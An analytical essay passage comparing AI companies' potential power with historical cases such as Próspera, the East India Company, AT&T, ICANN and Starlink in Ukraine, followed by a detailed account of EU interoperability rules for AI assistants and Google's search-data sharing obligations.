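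Six days later the state's lawyers filed a criminal complaint accusing him and the official who swore him in of treason and of usurping public functions (El Heraldo, *PGR acusa a dos figuras de ZEDE Próspera por traición*). The company said it was not a party to the complaint. It proposed talks the next day and promised to attract more than $1 billion of investment if Honduras let it operate (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026).

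Honduras has softened its position on settling investors' claims a little. In August an official in the state's legal office told La Prensa's *PGR* that it did not intend to settle them for now. By October the attorney general was inviting Próspera to explain its conditions for a settlement, though he said he had to enforce the supreme court's ruling.

#### What Próspera says about exit and voice

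Most people don't get to choose their government's rules, but the people and firms that moved to Próspera did. That would be a strong reason to leave them alone if the zone affected nobody else, but it also affects Hondurans who never chose it. Residents of Crawfish Rock, the village next door, feared losing their land to the zone, although the company promised not to take any. Other Hondurans could lose tax revenue if businesses moved there to pay less tax.

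These people used their voice by electing a president and a congress that opposed the zones, and Congress repealed the law. The company answers that Honduras had promised not to change the rules for 50 years, longer than twelve presidential terms. Investors need some assurance of this kind, because few would build a port if the next government could rewrite the rules. But a 50-year promise lets one congress bind voters who aren't born yet.

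Compensation is a reasonable compromise if it covers what investors actually spent and lost. Honduras could then afford to change its law. But the fear of losing a $10.7 billion claim might stop a poor country from trying. A treaty could then entrench a company's power even though the legislature was free to vote against it.

Próspera is weak evidence on whether competition improves government. The Honduran Congress repealed the law that allowed the zone less than five years after the state certified it, and a single zone can't show how competition among zones would work. The job figures also come from the company.

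### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

| | East India Company | Próspera | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal grant | Royal charters and an emperor's grant of taxing rights | A law that Honduras has repealed and its supreme court has voided | Ordinary incorporation and contracts, with no grant to govern |
| Armed force | About 260,000 soldiers | No army | None of their own, though several supply armies |
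| Revenue | Taxes and trade | Property, fees and local taxes | Customers and investors |
| Exit | Very hard for a Bengali peasant | Possible for firms and residents, less so for neighbours | Minutes for a chatbot user, years for a health service |
| Dependence on the home state | Charters, loans and military help | Protection under a US trade treaty | Courts, chips, electricity and permission to export |

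The comparison with AI companies is weakest on law and force. An AI company cannot jail anyone or tax people who never buy from it. Mukunda points out that drones may have made a quarter of a million soldiers unnecessary, and that OpenAI works with the defence firm Anduril on stopping enemy drones. But helping an army in this way does not give OpenAI command of it.

Home states can also control companies much faster now. News of what the East India Company had done took months to reach London, whereas Anthropic obeyed the US government's order of June 2026 at once. AI companies also have no distant territory whose taxes could pay for their independence.

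The comparison fits countries outside the company's home country better. Bengal's rulers could not restrain the East India Company. In the end only the British Parliament did, and for British reasons. Indonesia, whose immigration service runs on Amazon's cloud, is in a milder version of Bengal's position. American officials have more power over Amazon than Indonesian officials do, but less reason to use it on Indonesia's behalf. Indonesia can still leave Amazon's cloud, at some cost, whereas Bengal would have had to win a war to remove the Company.

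In one respect, AI could make a company harder to remove than the East India Company was, because such a company might not need people to carry out its orders. The East India Company governed through hundreds of thousands of Indian soldiers, and Parliament ended its rule after many of them rebelled in 1857. The railway boycott of 1894 also worked only because employees could refuse to handle Pullman's cars. Every company that has governed people has depended on other people to carry out its orders, so there is no historical example of one that could do without them. Electricity, telephone and satellite companies, which have held power without ruling any territory, needed their engineers just as much.

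## Railways, telephones, internet names and satellites in private hands

In 1885 a railway in Ohio charged George Rice, who ran a small oil refinery, 35 cents to carry each barrel of oil. It charged Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's company, 10 cents, and gave Standard 25 of the 35 cents Rice paid. The railway could help decide which refiner stayed in business, although unlike the East India Company it had no authority to govern anyone.

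### Railways and the duty to serve everyone

Railways competed for long journeys between big cities, but on short routes a farmer could often use only one line, as the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* explains. Railways charged more where customers had no choice, so a short trip could cost more than a longer one over the same track. They also gave their largest customers rebates that small farmers couldn't get.

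Several states tried to limit these prices in the 1870s, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that only Congress could regulate traffic between states. The next year Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which built on common carriage, an old duty to serve everyone on equal terms. Under English common law, innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers who offered their services to the public had to accept anyone who could pay a reasonable price.

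The act banned rebates. Railways had to publish their prices and give ten days' notice before raising them, and they couldn't charge more for a short trip than for a longer one that included it. They also had to exchange traffic with connecting lines on equal terms, but they didn't have to let a competitor use their tracks or stations.

A new Interstate Commerce Commission enforced these rules. It could reject an unjust price but not set a new one, according to the legal summary *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. A railway could replace a rejected price of $1.00 with one of 99 cents, and its customers would have to complain again. The rule on short trips applied only under "substantially similar circumstances", and in 1897 the Supreme Court let railways count competition at the more distant town as a difference in circumstances. The ruling left little of the rule in force, because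 competition was the usual reason the longer trip was cheaper.

In 1906 Congress let the commission set maximum prices. Fetter's *The Interstate Commerce Act Continued* records that Congress deleted the "similar circumstances" phrase in 1910. Customers therefore waited about twenty years for a law that worked.

The commission later protected the companies it regulated. Some railway owners had accepted regulation from the start because they saw it as the only way to stop ruinous competition, according to Sage American History's *The Sherman Anti-Trust Act*. In 1935 Congress gave the commission authority over interstate lorries, which made it hard for new hauliers to enter the business and undercut the railways. Congress removed most of these controls in 1980, and average rail prices fell by roughly half after inflation over the next twenty years.

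### Western Union and the Associated Press

In 1866 the Western Union Telegraph Company merged with its main rivals, which gave it control of almost the whole American telegraph network. The New York Associated Press, a group of newspapers that shared the cost of gathering news, sent its reports over Western Union's wires on favourable terms. Newspapers outside the group had to pay much more for news from distant cities.

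AP used this position to choose which newspapers could compete. In the 1880s it secretly agreed to give certain regional news agencies exclusive reports in return for a share of the money, according to *News Over the Wires*, a set of notes on Menahem Blondheim's history of the business. AP also slanted its coverage of the 1876 presidential election towards the Republican, Rutherford B. Hayes, while claiming to be objective.

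Western Union kept a copy of every telegram. History News Network reports that during the same election the company leaked one to the New York Times, which also supported Hayes, to stop him from conceding. Hayes won after months of dispute, though nobody can say how much the leak contributed. An AI company that stores its customers' questions could similarly leak far more revealing material.

Congress did little about either company. Wolff, in *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, notes that historians easily dismiss that law as a weak compromise, but he finds the debate behind it bold. The act made it easier for rivals to build lines and gave the government an option to buy existing ones, but the government never used it. The telephone did more than any law to end Western Union's dominance.

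In 1900 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that AP had to serve any newspaper that would pay, so AP reorganised itself in New York, where the ruling didn't apply. In 1945 the US Supreme Court struck down rules that let AP's members keep their local competitors from joining. By then newspapers could also buy news from other agencies, and many Americans got it by radio.

### How Bell won back the telephone

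Alexander Graham Bell's patents gave his company control of the American telephone industry until the patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies then started up, many of them in small towns that Bell's company had ignored. Between 1894 and 1907 the number of telephones grew by 23.7% a year, compared with 9.7% a year in the previous decade. By 1907 the independents had almost half of all telephones.

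The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which led the Bell System, refused to connect its network to those of rival telephone companies. According to Cybertelecom (2017), it also refused to sell them its superior equipment and used its ties to the banker J. P. Morgan to make it harder for them to raise money.

A company with the larger network can gain a powerful advantage by refusing to connect to smaller ones. Suppose 800 people in a town have Bell telephones and 200 use an independent company. A new customer can call 800 people by joining Bell but only 200 by joining the independent, so Bell can attract more customers even if its service is worse and costs more. If the two networks connect, the customer can call all 1,000 either way, and the companies have to compete on price and quality.

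The US government sued AT&T under competition law. On 19 December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president, settled the case with a letter promising that the company would sell its shares in Western Union, stop buying independent telephone companies and connect them to its long-distance lines. The independents welcomed the letter, known as the Kingsbury Commitment. But it didn't cover local calls, so the 200 people in the example could now call another city through Bell but still couldn't call Bell's customers across the street.

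Officials also weakened AT&T's promise to stop buying competitors. In 1914 the attorney general allowed local companies to merge even if one belonged to Bell, and from 1917 AT&T could buy independents if it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents, according to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*. In 1921 Congress let regulators exempt telephone mergers from competition law. Bell's share rose to 83% by 1939, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. On the letter's centenary, the FCC, the US communications regulator, published a text that calls the letter a milestone in AT&T's "strategy to dominate the market".

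The case for a single network was reasonable, since shops and doctors often had to pay for two telephones where two companies didn't connect, and state regulators thought one supervised company would serve more people. But regulators could have made the competing companies connect their local networks instead. Growth in the number of telephones slowed to 5.1% a year after 1907. Weaker competition may have contributed, though growth would probably have slowed anyway once the people who most wanted a telephone had one.

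### The Carterfone and the telephone socket

AT&T also forbade customers to attach equipment it had not supplied. Thomas Carter sold a device called the Carterfone that let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. The user placed a telephone handset in the device's cradle, so it had no wired connection to AT&T's network. AT&T still threatened to cut off customers who used the device.

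In 1968 the FCC ruled that customers could attach any device that didn't harm the telephone network. AT&T then required them to rent a protective box from a telephone company, supposedly to prevent electrical damage. Other manufacturers complained that this made their products more expensive. In the late 1970s the FCC replaced the box with technical standards, and any device that passed the tests could plug into a standard socket.

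Customers could then buy telephones, answering machines and fax machines from many companies. They could also attach modems, which later connected millions of homes to the internet without AT&T's permission. The rule was probably the most successful in the history of the Bell System, and one of the simplest. AT&T had a legitimate concern about damage to its network, but the FCC no longer let it decide alone which devices were dangerous.

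### The break-up of 1984

Competitors such as MCI also wanted to sell long-distance calls, but they could reach most homes only through Bell's local lines. AT&T owned those lines and had a strong reason to make the connection difficult. An MCI customer might have to dial more than twenty digits, while AT&T's customers dialed eleven for the same call.

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. History of Computer Communications reports that AT&T planned to challenge the suit's legality, delay it and seek help from Congress. The two sides settled in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies. The settlement barred the regional companies from selling most long-distance calls and required them to connect every long-distance company on equal terms.

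AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to a little under half by 1996. Prices fell too, but partly because regulators moved some of the cost of local lines from long-distance calls to customers' monthly bills. The regional companies had little reason to favour AT&T over MCI because they no longer belonged to AT&T and didn't sell the same long-distance service. But most households could still get local service from only one company.

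### Why the leasing duty of 1996 disappointed

Congress tried to bring competition to local calls with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Regional phone companies had to lease parts of their networks, such as the wire to a customer's home, to competitors at prices based on cost. In return, the regional companies could sell long-distance calls once they had opened their local markets.

Competitors' share of local lines rose from about 4% at the end of 1999 to about 18% at the end of 2004. But they served about half of those lines by leasing the regional company's whole service, including its switches, so many of them mainly did the marketing and billing. After a court struck down key rules in 2004, the FCC phased out this cheap lease. AT&T and MCI, which had relied on it, had already stopped seeking new household customers. Two of the regional companies agreed to buy them in 2005, and one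 took AT&T's name.

One reason for the disappointment is that the regional companies were supposed to help competitors take their customers. If each customer brings a regional company $20 a month in profit, keeping 100,000 of them by handling orders slowly is worth $2 million a month. Verizon, one of the regional companies, paid about $13 million in 2000 after it failed to fill competitors' orders properly. At this illustrative rate, the profit from slow handling would cover that payment in less than seven months.

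Lease prices were a second problem. The FCC told states to base them on what an efficient new network would cost, not on what the existing one had cost. If a line cost $20 a month to provide on the old network but $12 on an efficient new one, a price of $12 would make leasing attractive but give companies little reason to build another line. At $20, few competitors would be able to offer customers a better deal. Companies and regulators fought in court for eight years over prices and the list of parts. Investors stopped funding many of the new companies when telecommunications shares crashed after 2000.

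Leasing worked better for broadband in Britain. In January 2006 BT put its local lines in a separate division, Openreach, which had to treat BT's competitors the same as the rest of BT. Competitors were leasing about 200,000 lines at the end of 2005 and more than 5 million by the end of 2008. Separation wasn't the only cause, since leasing prices also fell. But the increase fits the American experience, where equal access worked in 1984, when the owner of the lines wasn't competing for the same customers, and worked poorly after 1996, when it was.

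American households eventually got more choice, mainly from companies that built their own networks. Cable companies sold calls over their television lines, and most American adults now live in homes without a landline.

### Internet names and the end of US oversight

A computer looking for nhs.uk or microsoft.com first needs to know which machines keep the records for .uk and .com. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, has managed the master list of these endings since 1998. Almost nobody can reach a website whose ending isn't on the list. ICANN owns few of the machines involved, and its control depends on network operators continuing to use the same list.

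ICANN originally managed the list under contract to the US Commerce Department, which approved every change. Other governments disliked the arrangement, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of US surveillance in 2013. In 2014 the department offered to give up its role if ICANN and its users could agree on a plan that kept the system secure and the internet open. It said it would reject any plan that handed control to governments. Some Republican senators objected, and four states sued to stop the change. A judge refused to block it, and the contract ended on 1 October 2016.

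Groups representing businesses, engineers, internet users and governments can now reject ICANN's budget and dismiss its board. Governments mainly give advice, and the board needs a 60% vote to reject advice that no government opposes. Brazil and Peru opposed Amazon's application for the domain ending .amazon for years because the name also belongs to a region and a river, but ICANN approved it in 2019.

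ICANN is also still subject to American law. In 2020 it blocked an investment firm's $1.1 billion purchase of the organisation that runs .org, two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to. Many charities that use .org were relieved, but the episode supports critics who say US oversight has changed form more than it has ended. Russia and China would prefer governments to have a bigger role, perhaps through the United Nations.

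Only part of the .com business has been opened to competition. Network Solutions was once the only company that sold .com names, for up to $50 a year. After ICANN let others sell them in 1999, the price fell to around $10. But every seller still has to pay Verisign, which runs the .com records, an annual fee for each name, and that fee has risen from $6 to more than $10. With more than 150 million .com names, each extra dollar brings Verisign over $150 million a year. The US government still has some say over the fee under a separate agreement with Verisign.

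Most states accept ICANN despite these complaints, probably because it does one narrow job and rarely uses its power to punish anyone. In February 2022, days after the Russian invasion began, Ukraine asked ICANN to take Russia's .ru ending off the internet. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the internet working. If it had agreed, other governments would have had a strong reason to build a separate list of endings.

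### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, also became part of the war in 2022, but unlike ICANN, its owner has not stayed neutral. Russia destroyed much of Ukraine's communications network during the invasion, and Starlink replaced a large part of it. The service has more than 11,000 satellites, and Ukrainian soldiers say no competitor can match it, according to the explainer *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*. Ukraine also uses Starshield, a military version that relies on the same satellites.

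In UA.News' *Musk Explained Why He Is Restricting Ukraine's Use of Starlink* (2026), Musk says Ukraine's front line might collapse immediately if SpaceX switched Starlink off.

| When | What is well established | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Ukrainian sea drones attacking the Russian fleet at Sevastopol had no Starlink connection | Whether Musk cut the service off. He says it was never active over Crimea because of sanctions |
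| February 2026 | SpaceX blocked Russian forces' terminals by serving only those on a list approved by Ukraine | How badly this disrupted Russian attacks |
| 14–24 October 2026 | Starshield terminals lost their connection above 160 km/h, and Ukraine cancelled some missions | Who ordered the limit |
| From 12 November 2026 | President Zelensky said the limit had returned | Whether it had. SpaceX says nothing changed |

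Reuters also reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a 2022 counter-offensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

The February restriction helped Ukraine. Russia had been fitting Starlink terminals to attack drones, and Ukraine's defence ministry asked Musk for help. Večernji list's *Rusi paralizirani na bojištu, Ukrajinci* reports that an adviser to the ministry said the cut-off had stopped Russian assaults in many areas, but that Reuters could not verify its scale. The same control would let a company cut off the country it had helped.

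In October the speed limit cut off fast interceptor drones, which protect Ukrainian cities from Russia's jet-powered drones. Musk said the US government owned and controlled Starshield, while the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the decision was up to SpaceX. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites sources who blame the president's staff. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* blames Musk, as does the Wall Street Journal. The reports could all be partly right, since an official might have asked for a limit that Musk then chose to impose. Trump was then pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, but Starshield doesn't work over Russian territory.

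Musk gave a different explanation for commercial Starlink on the day service returned. He wrote that Ukraine had broken the terms of service by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed that "loophole". Ukrainian officials denied it. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, reports that Musk allowed "civilian or defensive use", but under the written terms Starlink is not intended for defensive weapons either, so Ukraine couldn't tell from the contract what SpaceX would permit.

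American oversight has produced few answers. The Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate, according to Інтерфакс-Україна's *Комітет Сенату США вимагає зберегти для розслідувань документи щодо уповільнення Starshield*. Two senators gave SpaceX until 30 November to explain who had authorised the October limit. IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, who is expected to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, also questioned whether he could keep supporting money for SpaceX's government systems. Congress could use that money as leverage over SpaceX, but Ukraine has no comparable leverage.

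Competition will take years to help. The EU plans to launch the first of 348 satellites for its IRIS² network in 2029, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk's Starlink Admission Sparks Global Race for Independent Satellite Networks*. The network would be about a thirtieth of Starlink's present size, though a network for governments doesn't need to serve millions of customers. The European company Eutelsat already runs hundreds of satellites, which could provide a partial backup sooner.

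### Lessons for AI

Most of the remedies that worked took at least a decade, even after the first serious legal step.

| Problem | First serious step | Remedy that worked | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal railway prices | Interstate Commerce Act, 1887 | Power to set maximum prices, 1906 | 19 |
| AP's exclusion of newspapers | Illinois ruling, 1900 | US Supreme Court ruling, 1945 | 45 |
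| Bell's ban on attachments | Carterfone ruling, 1968 | Open technical standards, late 1970s | About 10 |
| Bell's hold on long distance | Justice Department suit, 1974 | Break-up, 1984 | 10 |

At this pace, a remedy aimed at one AI model would arrive far too late, because the leading model has recently changed every few weeks. Remedies for chips and cloud services are more likely to arrive in time, because the same few companies have led those markets for years.

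Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that governments must act before control of data, computing and models becomes entrenched, because afterwards "the debate will be over". That is too strong, since the Bell System had dominated American telephones for most of a century when the government broke it up. But the delay harmed people, and the government could still enforce the break-up without AT&T's help. A late remedy would be harder to carry out if an AI company supplied the software that courts and regulators used.

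The Carterfone rule suggests a practical approach to connecting AI systems. Brookings points out that AI developers control the interfaces through which other software uses their models. When OpenAI changed its interfaces for GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications needed costly changes. An AI company may have good security reasons to refuse a connection, but it may also exaggerate them, as AT&T did. An independent test would let safe products connect without leaving the decision to a competitor.

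Common carriage is harder to apply to AI. It would stop a developer from giving a favoured customer better prices or earlier access. But a strict version would also have forced Microsoft to keep serving the Israeli surveillance unit and Anthropic to accept every lawful military use. A law could require equal prices and still let developers refuse certain uses, provided they published their restrictions and applied them to every customer. Regulators would then have to watch for restrictions written to exclude a competitor.

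Equal terms are also easier to enforce when a network's owner doesn't compete with the companies that depend on it. This supports Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal to keep some layers of the AI industry separate. A cloud company that sells its own AI models has much the same incentive to treat rival developers badly as the regional telephone companies had after 1996.

Regulation can also protect the companies it is meant to control. The Kingsbury Commitment ended a lawsuit and left AT&T free to rebuild its monopoly with officials' approval. The Interstate Commerce Commission restricted lorries that could have undercut the railways. Large AI companies might likewise welcome licences or safety duties that smaller rivals can't afford. But this doesn't mean the companies would have behaved better without rules, since AT&T refused to connect competitors to its network before it faced much regulation.

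Ukraine needs protection that a fair price or an equal connection can't provide. Its soldiers could have paid the same as everyone else and still lost their interceptors when somebody in America imposed a speed limit. A government that depends on a foreign AI company in war needs a second system that already works, because neither a court nor a competitor will restore service in time.

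## Laws that make AI systems and platforms work together

The EU is trying to open smartphones to rival AI assistants faster than American regulators opened the telephone network. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered Google to let other companies' assistants use the Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, uses. The order is an interoperability mandate, which legally requires a company to let rivals' systems connect to its own.

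The order requiring Google to open certain Android features rests on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places ongoing duties on the largest platform companies, known as gatekeepers. Google had to comply with the DMA from March 2024 and must open the features by August 2027. If the courts leave the order unchanged, this remedy will have taken about three and a half years. Ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy, according to Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank.

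### Why a better service can still lose

Suppose a messaging service is worth its quality plus the number of people a user can reach on it, and one unit of quality is worth as much as one more person. An established service has 90 users and an entrant has 10. A new customer will choose the entrant only if

entrant's quality + 10 > established service's quality + 90

The entrant therefore has to be better by more than 80 units. If the two services connect fully, users of either one can reach all 100 people, and being better by any amount is enough.

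Partial connection helps much less. If one in five of the larger service's users agrees to receive messages from outside, the entrant's customers can reach 28 people (10 + 18). The larger service's customers can still reach at least 90, so the entrant has to be better in other ways by more than the value of reaching 62 people.

A similar calculation applies to the apps and devices an AI assistant can work with, although people don't choose an assistant mainly to reach other users. If Gemini can act in 90 of the apps people use and a rival can act in 10, the rival has to be far better at everything else to compete.

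Connecting services doesn't make them cheaper to build. Suppose the established company has 90 million users and the entrant has 10 million, and each must spend €900 million a year on computing power, data and staff to offer an equally good AI model. The annual cost per user is €10 for the established company and €90 for the entrant. An interoperability law doesn't fund that difference, so the entrant needs investors who will cover it until enough customers switch.

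### Four kinds of connection

| What a customer wants to do | Main rule or standard | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Take their own data elsewhere | The DMA for gatekeepers' services; the EU Data Act for connected devices | The new service must be able to use the data |
| Change cloud or AI supplier | The EU Data Act | Rebuilding and retesting software |
| Use a rival's assistant on a phone | The DMA | Building an assistant as good as the phone maker's |
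| Have AI agents from different makers work together | Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), both voluntary | Any company can refuse to connect |

Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, cloud customers in the EU need to give no more than two months' notice before switching, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. The provider can take up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers will be banned from charging for switching, including for transferring data out. Microsoft and Amazon have so far promised this to British customers only voluntarily. A Commission proposal of November 2025 would exempt older contracts for custom-made services from most of these duties, and governments have many such contracts.

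The Data Act helps less with switching AI models, because a supplier doesn't have to hand over its model and another model will answer the same request differently. If a ministry uses a model for 40 tasks and needs five working days to retest each task, switching takes 200 working days of staff time, even if the data transfer is free.

MCP and A2A are technical standards for connecting agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Suppose a traveller uses an agent to change a flight. Under A2A, the airline's agent publishes a description of what it can do. The traveller's agent reads it, sends the request and receives updates until the task is finished. The airline's agent may look up seats in the booking system through MCP, which gives models a common way to use tools and data.

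Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation's board controls money and membership, while MCP's own maintainers make the technical decisions. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Representatives of eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, were to steer its development.

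By December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers, each offering tools or data to models, and 97 million monthly downloads of the software for building with MCP. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all supported it. More than 100 companies had backed A2A by the time Google gave it away. MCP has clearly spread beyond Anthropic, but the download count includes automated downloads, and a company can back a standard without using it much. The evidence of A2A's adoption is weaker because a list of backers doesn't show how often agents from different companies work together.

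### What Google must open on Android

The European Commission's press release *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026, IP/26/1634) puts Android's share of EU mobile users at 60%. Google and Apple together control over 99% of handsets in the EU, according to Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group that welcomed the decision. A company that wants to offer a mobile assistant in Europe therefore has to reach people through Google or Apple, its two biggest competitors.

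The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, named after Google's parent company, sets out eleven features that Google must share.

| Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Wake word | Respond to a spoken name, even when the display is off | No |
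| Central access to app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions unprompted, such as showing a flight number when a partner asks for it | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured integration with apps | Carry out set tasks, such as sending a message or scheduling a meeting | Yes |
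| Screen automation | Operate an app in the background as a person would | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings, such as turning off Bluetooth | Yes |
| Built-in AI models | Use models already on the phone on the same terms as Google | No |
| Installing AI models | Run its own models on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google must provide all this for free, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It can't limit access to the phone's default assistant, though users still have to consent. Whenever it adds something to one of these features for Gemini, it must make the addition available to rivals at the same time.

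Under the published measures, structured integration will let a certified assistant draft emails in Gmail, manage a calendar, take material from Google Docs and place phone calls, according to the security news site The Hacker News. That should make rival assistants much more useful to people who already rely on Google's apps.

### Who decides which assistants qualify

Google must set up a certification programme for the five restricted features. Google and independent certifiers will both assess assistants, and each assessment must finish within four weeks. Google may test whether an assistant:

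- asks the user again before a sensitive or irreversible action;
- limits accidental disclosure of data;
- meets basic standards of app security;
- resists attacks that would make it act against the user's wishes.

Google needs the Commission's approval to go beyond these criteria, and Gemini has to meet the same conditions. Google can suspend an assistant only if it has consistent evidence of practices causing severe and immediate harm, and it must share that evidence with the Commission and the certifiers. Users can let an uncertified assistant use the restricted features on their phones.

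Google still has considerable discretion. It writes the tests and approves the outside certifiers, so if few certifiers apply, most rivals will have to ask Google itself for a certificate. The two most detailed readings of the measures disagree about whether Google can revoke a certificate granted by an outside certifier. According to The Hacker News, it can't, but it can withdraw the certifier's approval. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis from Wolters Kluwer, says Google can revoke any certificate.

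That analysis sharply criticises the whole programme. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper must not choose which companies benefit from interoperability. It now lets Google check whether competitors are "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", a standard that no regulator can measure directly. The Commission also dropped several requirements for Google to provide particular programming interfaces, which outsiders could have tested, and no longer requires Google to automatically submit public versions of most progress reports.

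The criticism of the vague criteria is persuasive, but the Commission had a reason to treat assistants differently from the headphones and watches that connect to an iPhone. An assistant that can read messages and spend money can do more harm. The Commission could have accounted for this risk without letting Google write the tests, much as the American telephone regulator replaced AT&T's judgement with published technical standards.

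Google won these changes after the April draft, which contained no restricted features and set a January 2027 deadline for most other features. Google and its competitors now have longer to prepare.

| Deadline | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| November 2026 | Finish the anonymised search dataset |
| January 2027 | Set its price and begin sharing search data |
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft certification terms for comment |
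| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and accept applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Open the features, in the next major version of Android |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once |

A company that applies on 1 May and passes should have its certificate by the end of the month, about two months before the features open. But it won't know the final tests until the day it can apply, so it may need longer to change its product.

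### Sharing what people search for

In a second decision on the same day, the Commission specified how Google must share search data with rivals. Google has held more than 90% of the European search market for decades. Each search helps Google learn which results people find useful, which improves its results and brings in more searches. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) argues that sharing the data should reduce this advantage.

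The DMA already required Google to share search data, but no rivals made meaningful use of what Google offered. Google's privacy protections removed between 90 and 100% of unique queries, according to the search half of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. PPC Land, a marketing news site, calls the remaining data close to useless. A small search engine already sees plenty of searches for the weather but few for an unusual medical condition, so it most needs data on the rare searches.

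Google must now anonymise the data in three steps:

1. It removes usernames, internet addresses, exact times and other details that could link one person's searches together.
2. It deletes searches that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, passwords or street addresses.
3. It makes the remaining details less precise until every user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, device type and language.

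The third step doesn't require 1,000 people to have made the same search. If only 300 people in a town search in Swedish on tablets, Google could replace the town with its region, and an unusual search from one of them could stay in the dataset.

Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* reports that Google's competition director, Oliver Bethell, says the company will have to share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". The Commission says Google will not share any search histories. However, searches can identify people even after their names are removed. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of names, and reporters identified one woman by reading all her searches. Removing the links between searches prevents this method, but a single search can still identify someone, so recipients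 must also keep the data separate from other datasets and pass yearly audits.

Search engines and AI chatbots that search the web can apply for the data if they have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and have either operated there for two years or raised more than €50 million. The data will be at least a week old, and each recipient can have it for up to five years. Each recipient pays a share of the cost of providing the data, plus a limited return. If preparing the dataset costs €10 million, ten recipients would each pay €1 million towards it, but two would each pay €5 million. The data could therefore be expensive for the first companies to sign up if few others join them.

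Recipients can't use the data to train general-purpose AI models. A chatbot could use it to find better web pages for its answers, but a developer with a weak model would still have to find the computing power and training data to build a better one.

### Google's appeal

On 29 September Google announced that it had appealed against both decisions to the General Court, the EU's second-highest court. It also asked the court for interim relief, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). An appeal doesn't by itself suspend an EU decision, so Google has to keep preparing to comply with both unless the court suspends them.

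Neither decision carries a fine, because the Commission was only specifying what Google must do. A company that breaks the DMA can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, or 20% for repeated breaches. Google's parent had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so a 10% fine would be about $40 billion. The Commission's fines have so far been much smaller. A week after the Android decision, it fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and restricting businesses that use its app store, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

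ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, objected that the draft Android measures would treat Google like a public utility and reduce its incentive to innovate. That worry is reasonable for features that Google would build only if it could keep them to itself for a while. But other companies have less incentive to innovate on Android if Google can keep their products from working properly. The Commission expects this second effect to be larger, though neither side has good evidence yet.

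### Why Europeans don't have Apple's new assistant

Apple released a new version of its assistant, Siri AI, on 14 September, but not on iPhones or iPads in the EU. Apple says in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that European regulators want it to give any assistant almost unlimited access to a phone. Such an assistant could read messages, make purchases and act in any app, and criminals might hijack it to steal passwords or photos.

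Apple proposed to put an intermediary, called Trusted System Agent, between other companies' assistants and the phone. It would have phased this in over 18 months while offering Siri AI from the start. The European Commission refused. MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026) reports that, by the Commission's account, Apple asked for a blanket exemption from its interoperability duties, which the law doesn't allow. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier also said Apple had failed to develop solutions that met the EU's privacy and security standards, according to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*.

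Apple's and the Commission's accounts may describe much the same offer. If Apple had begun its 18 months when Siri AI came out, rivals might not have had equal access until March 2028. Apple could call that delay a careful introduction, while the Commission could call it a temporary exemption for a company with a strong interest in a head start.

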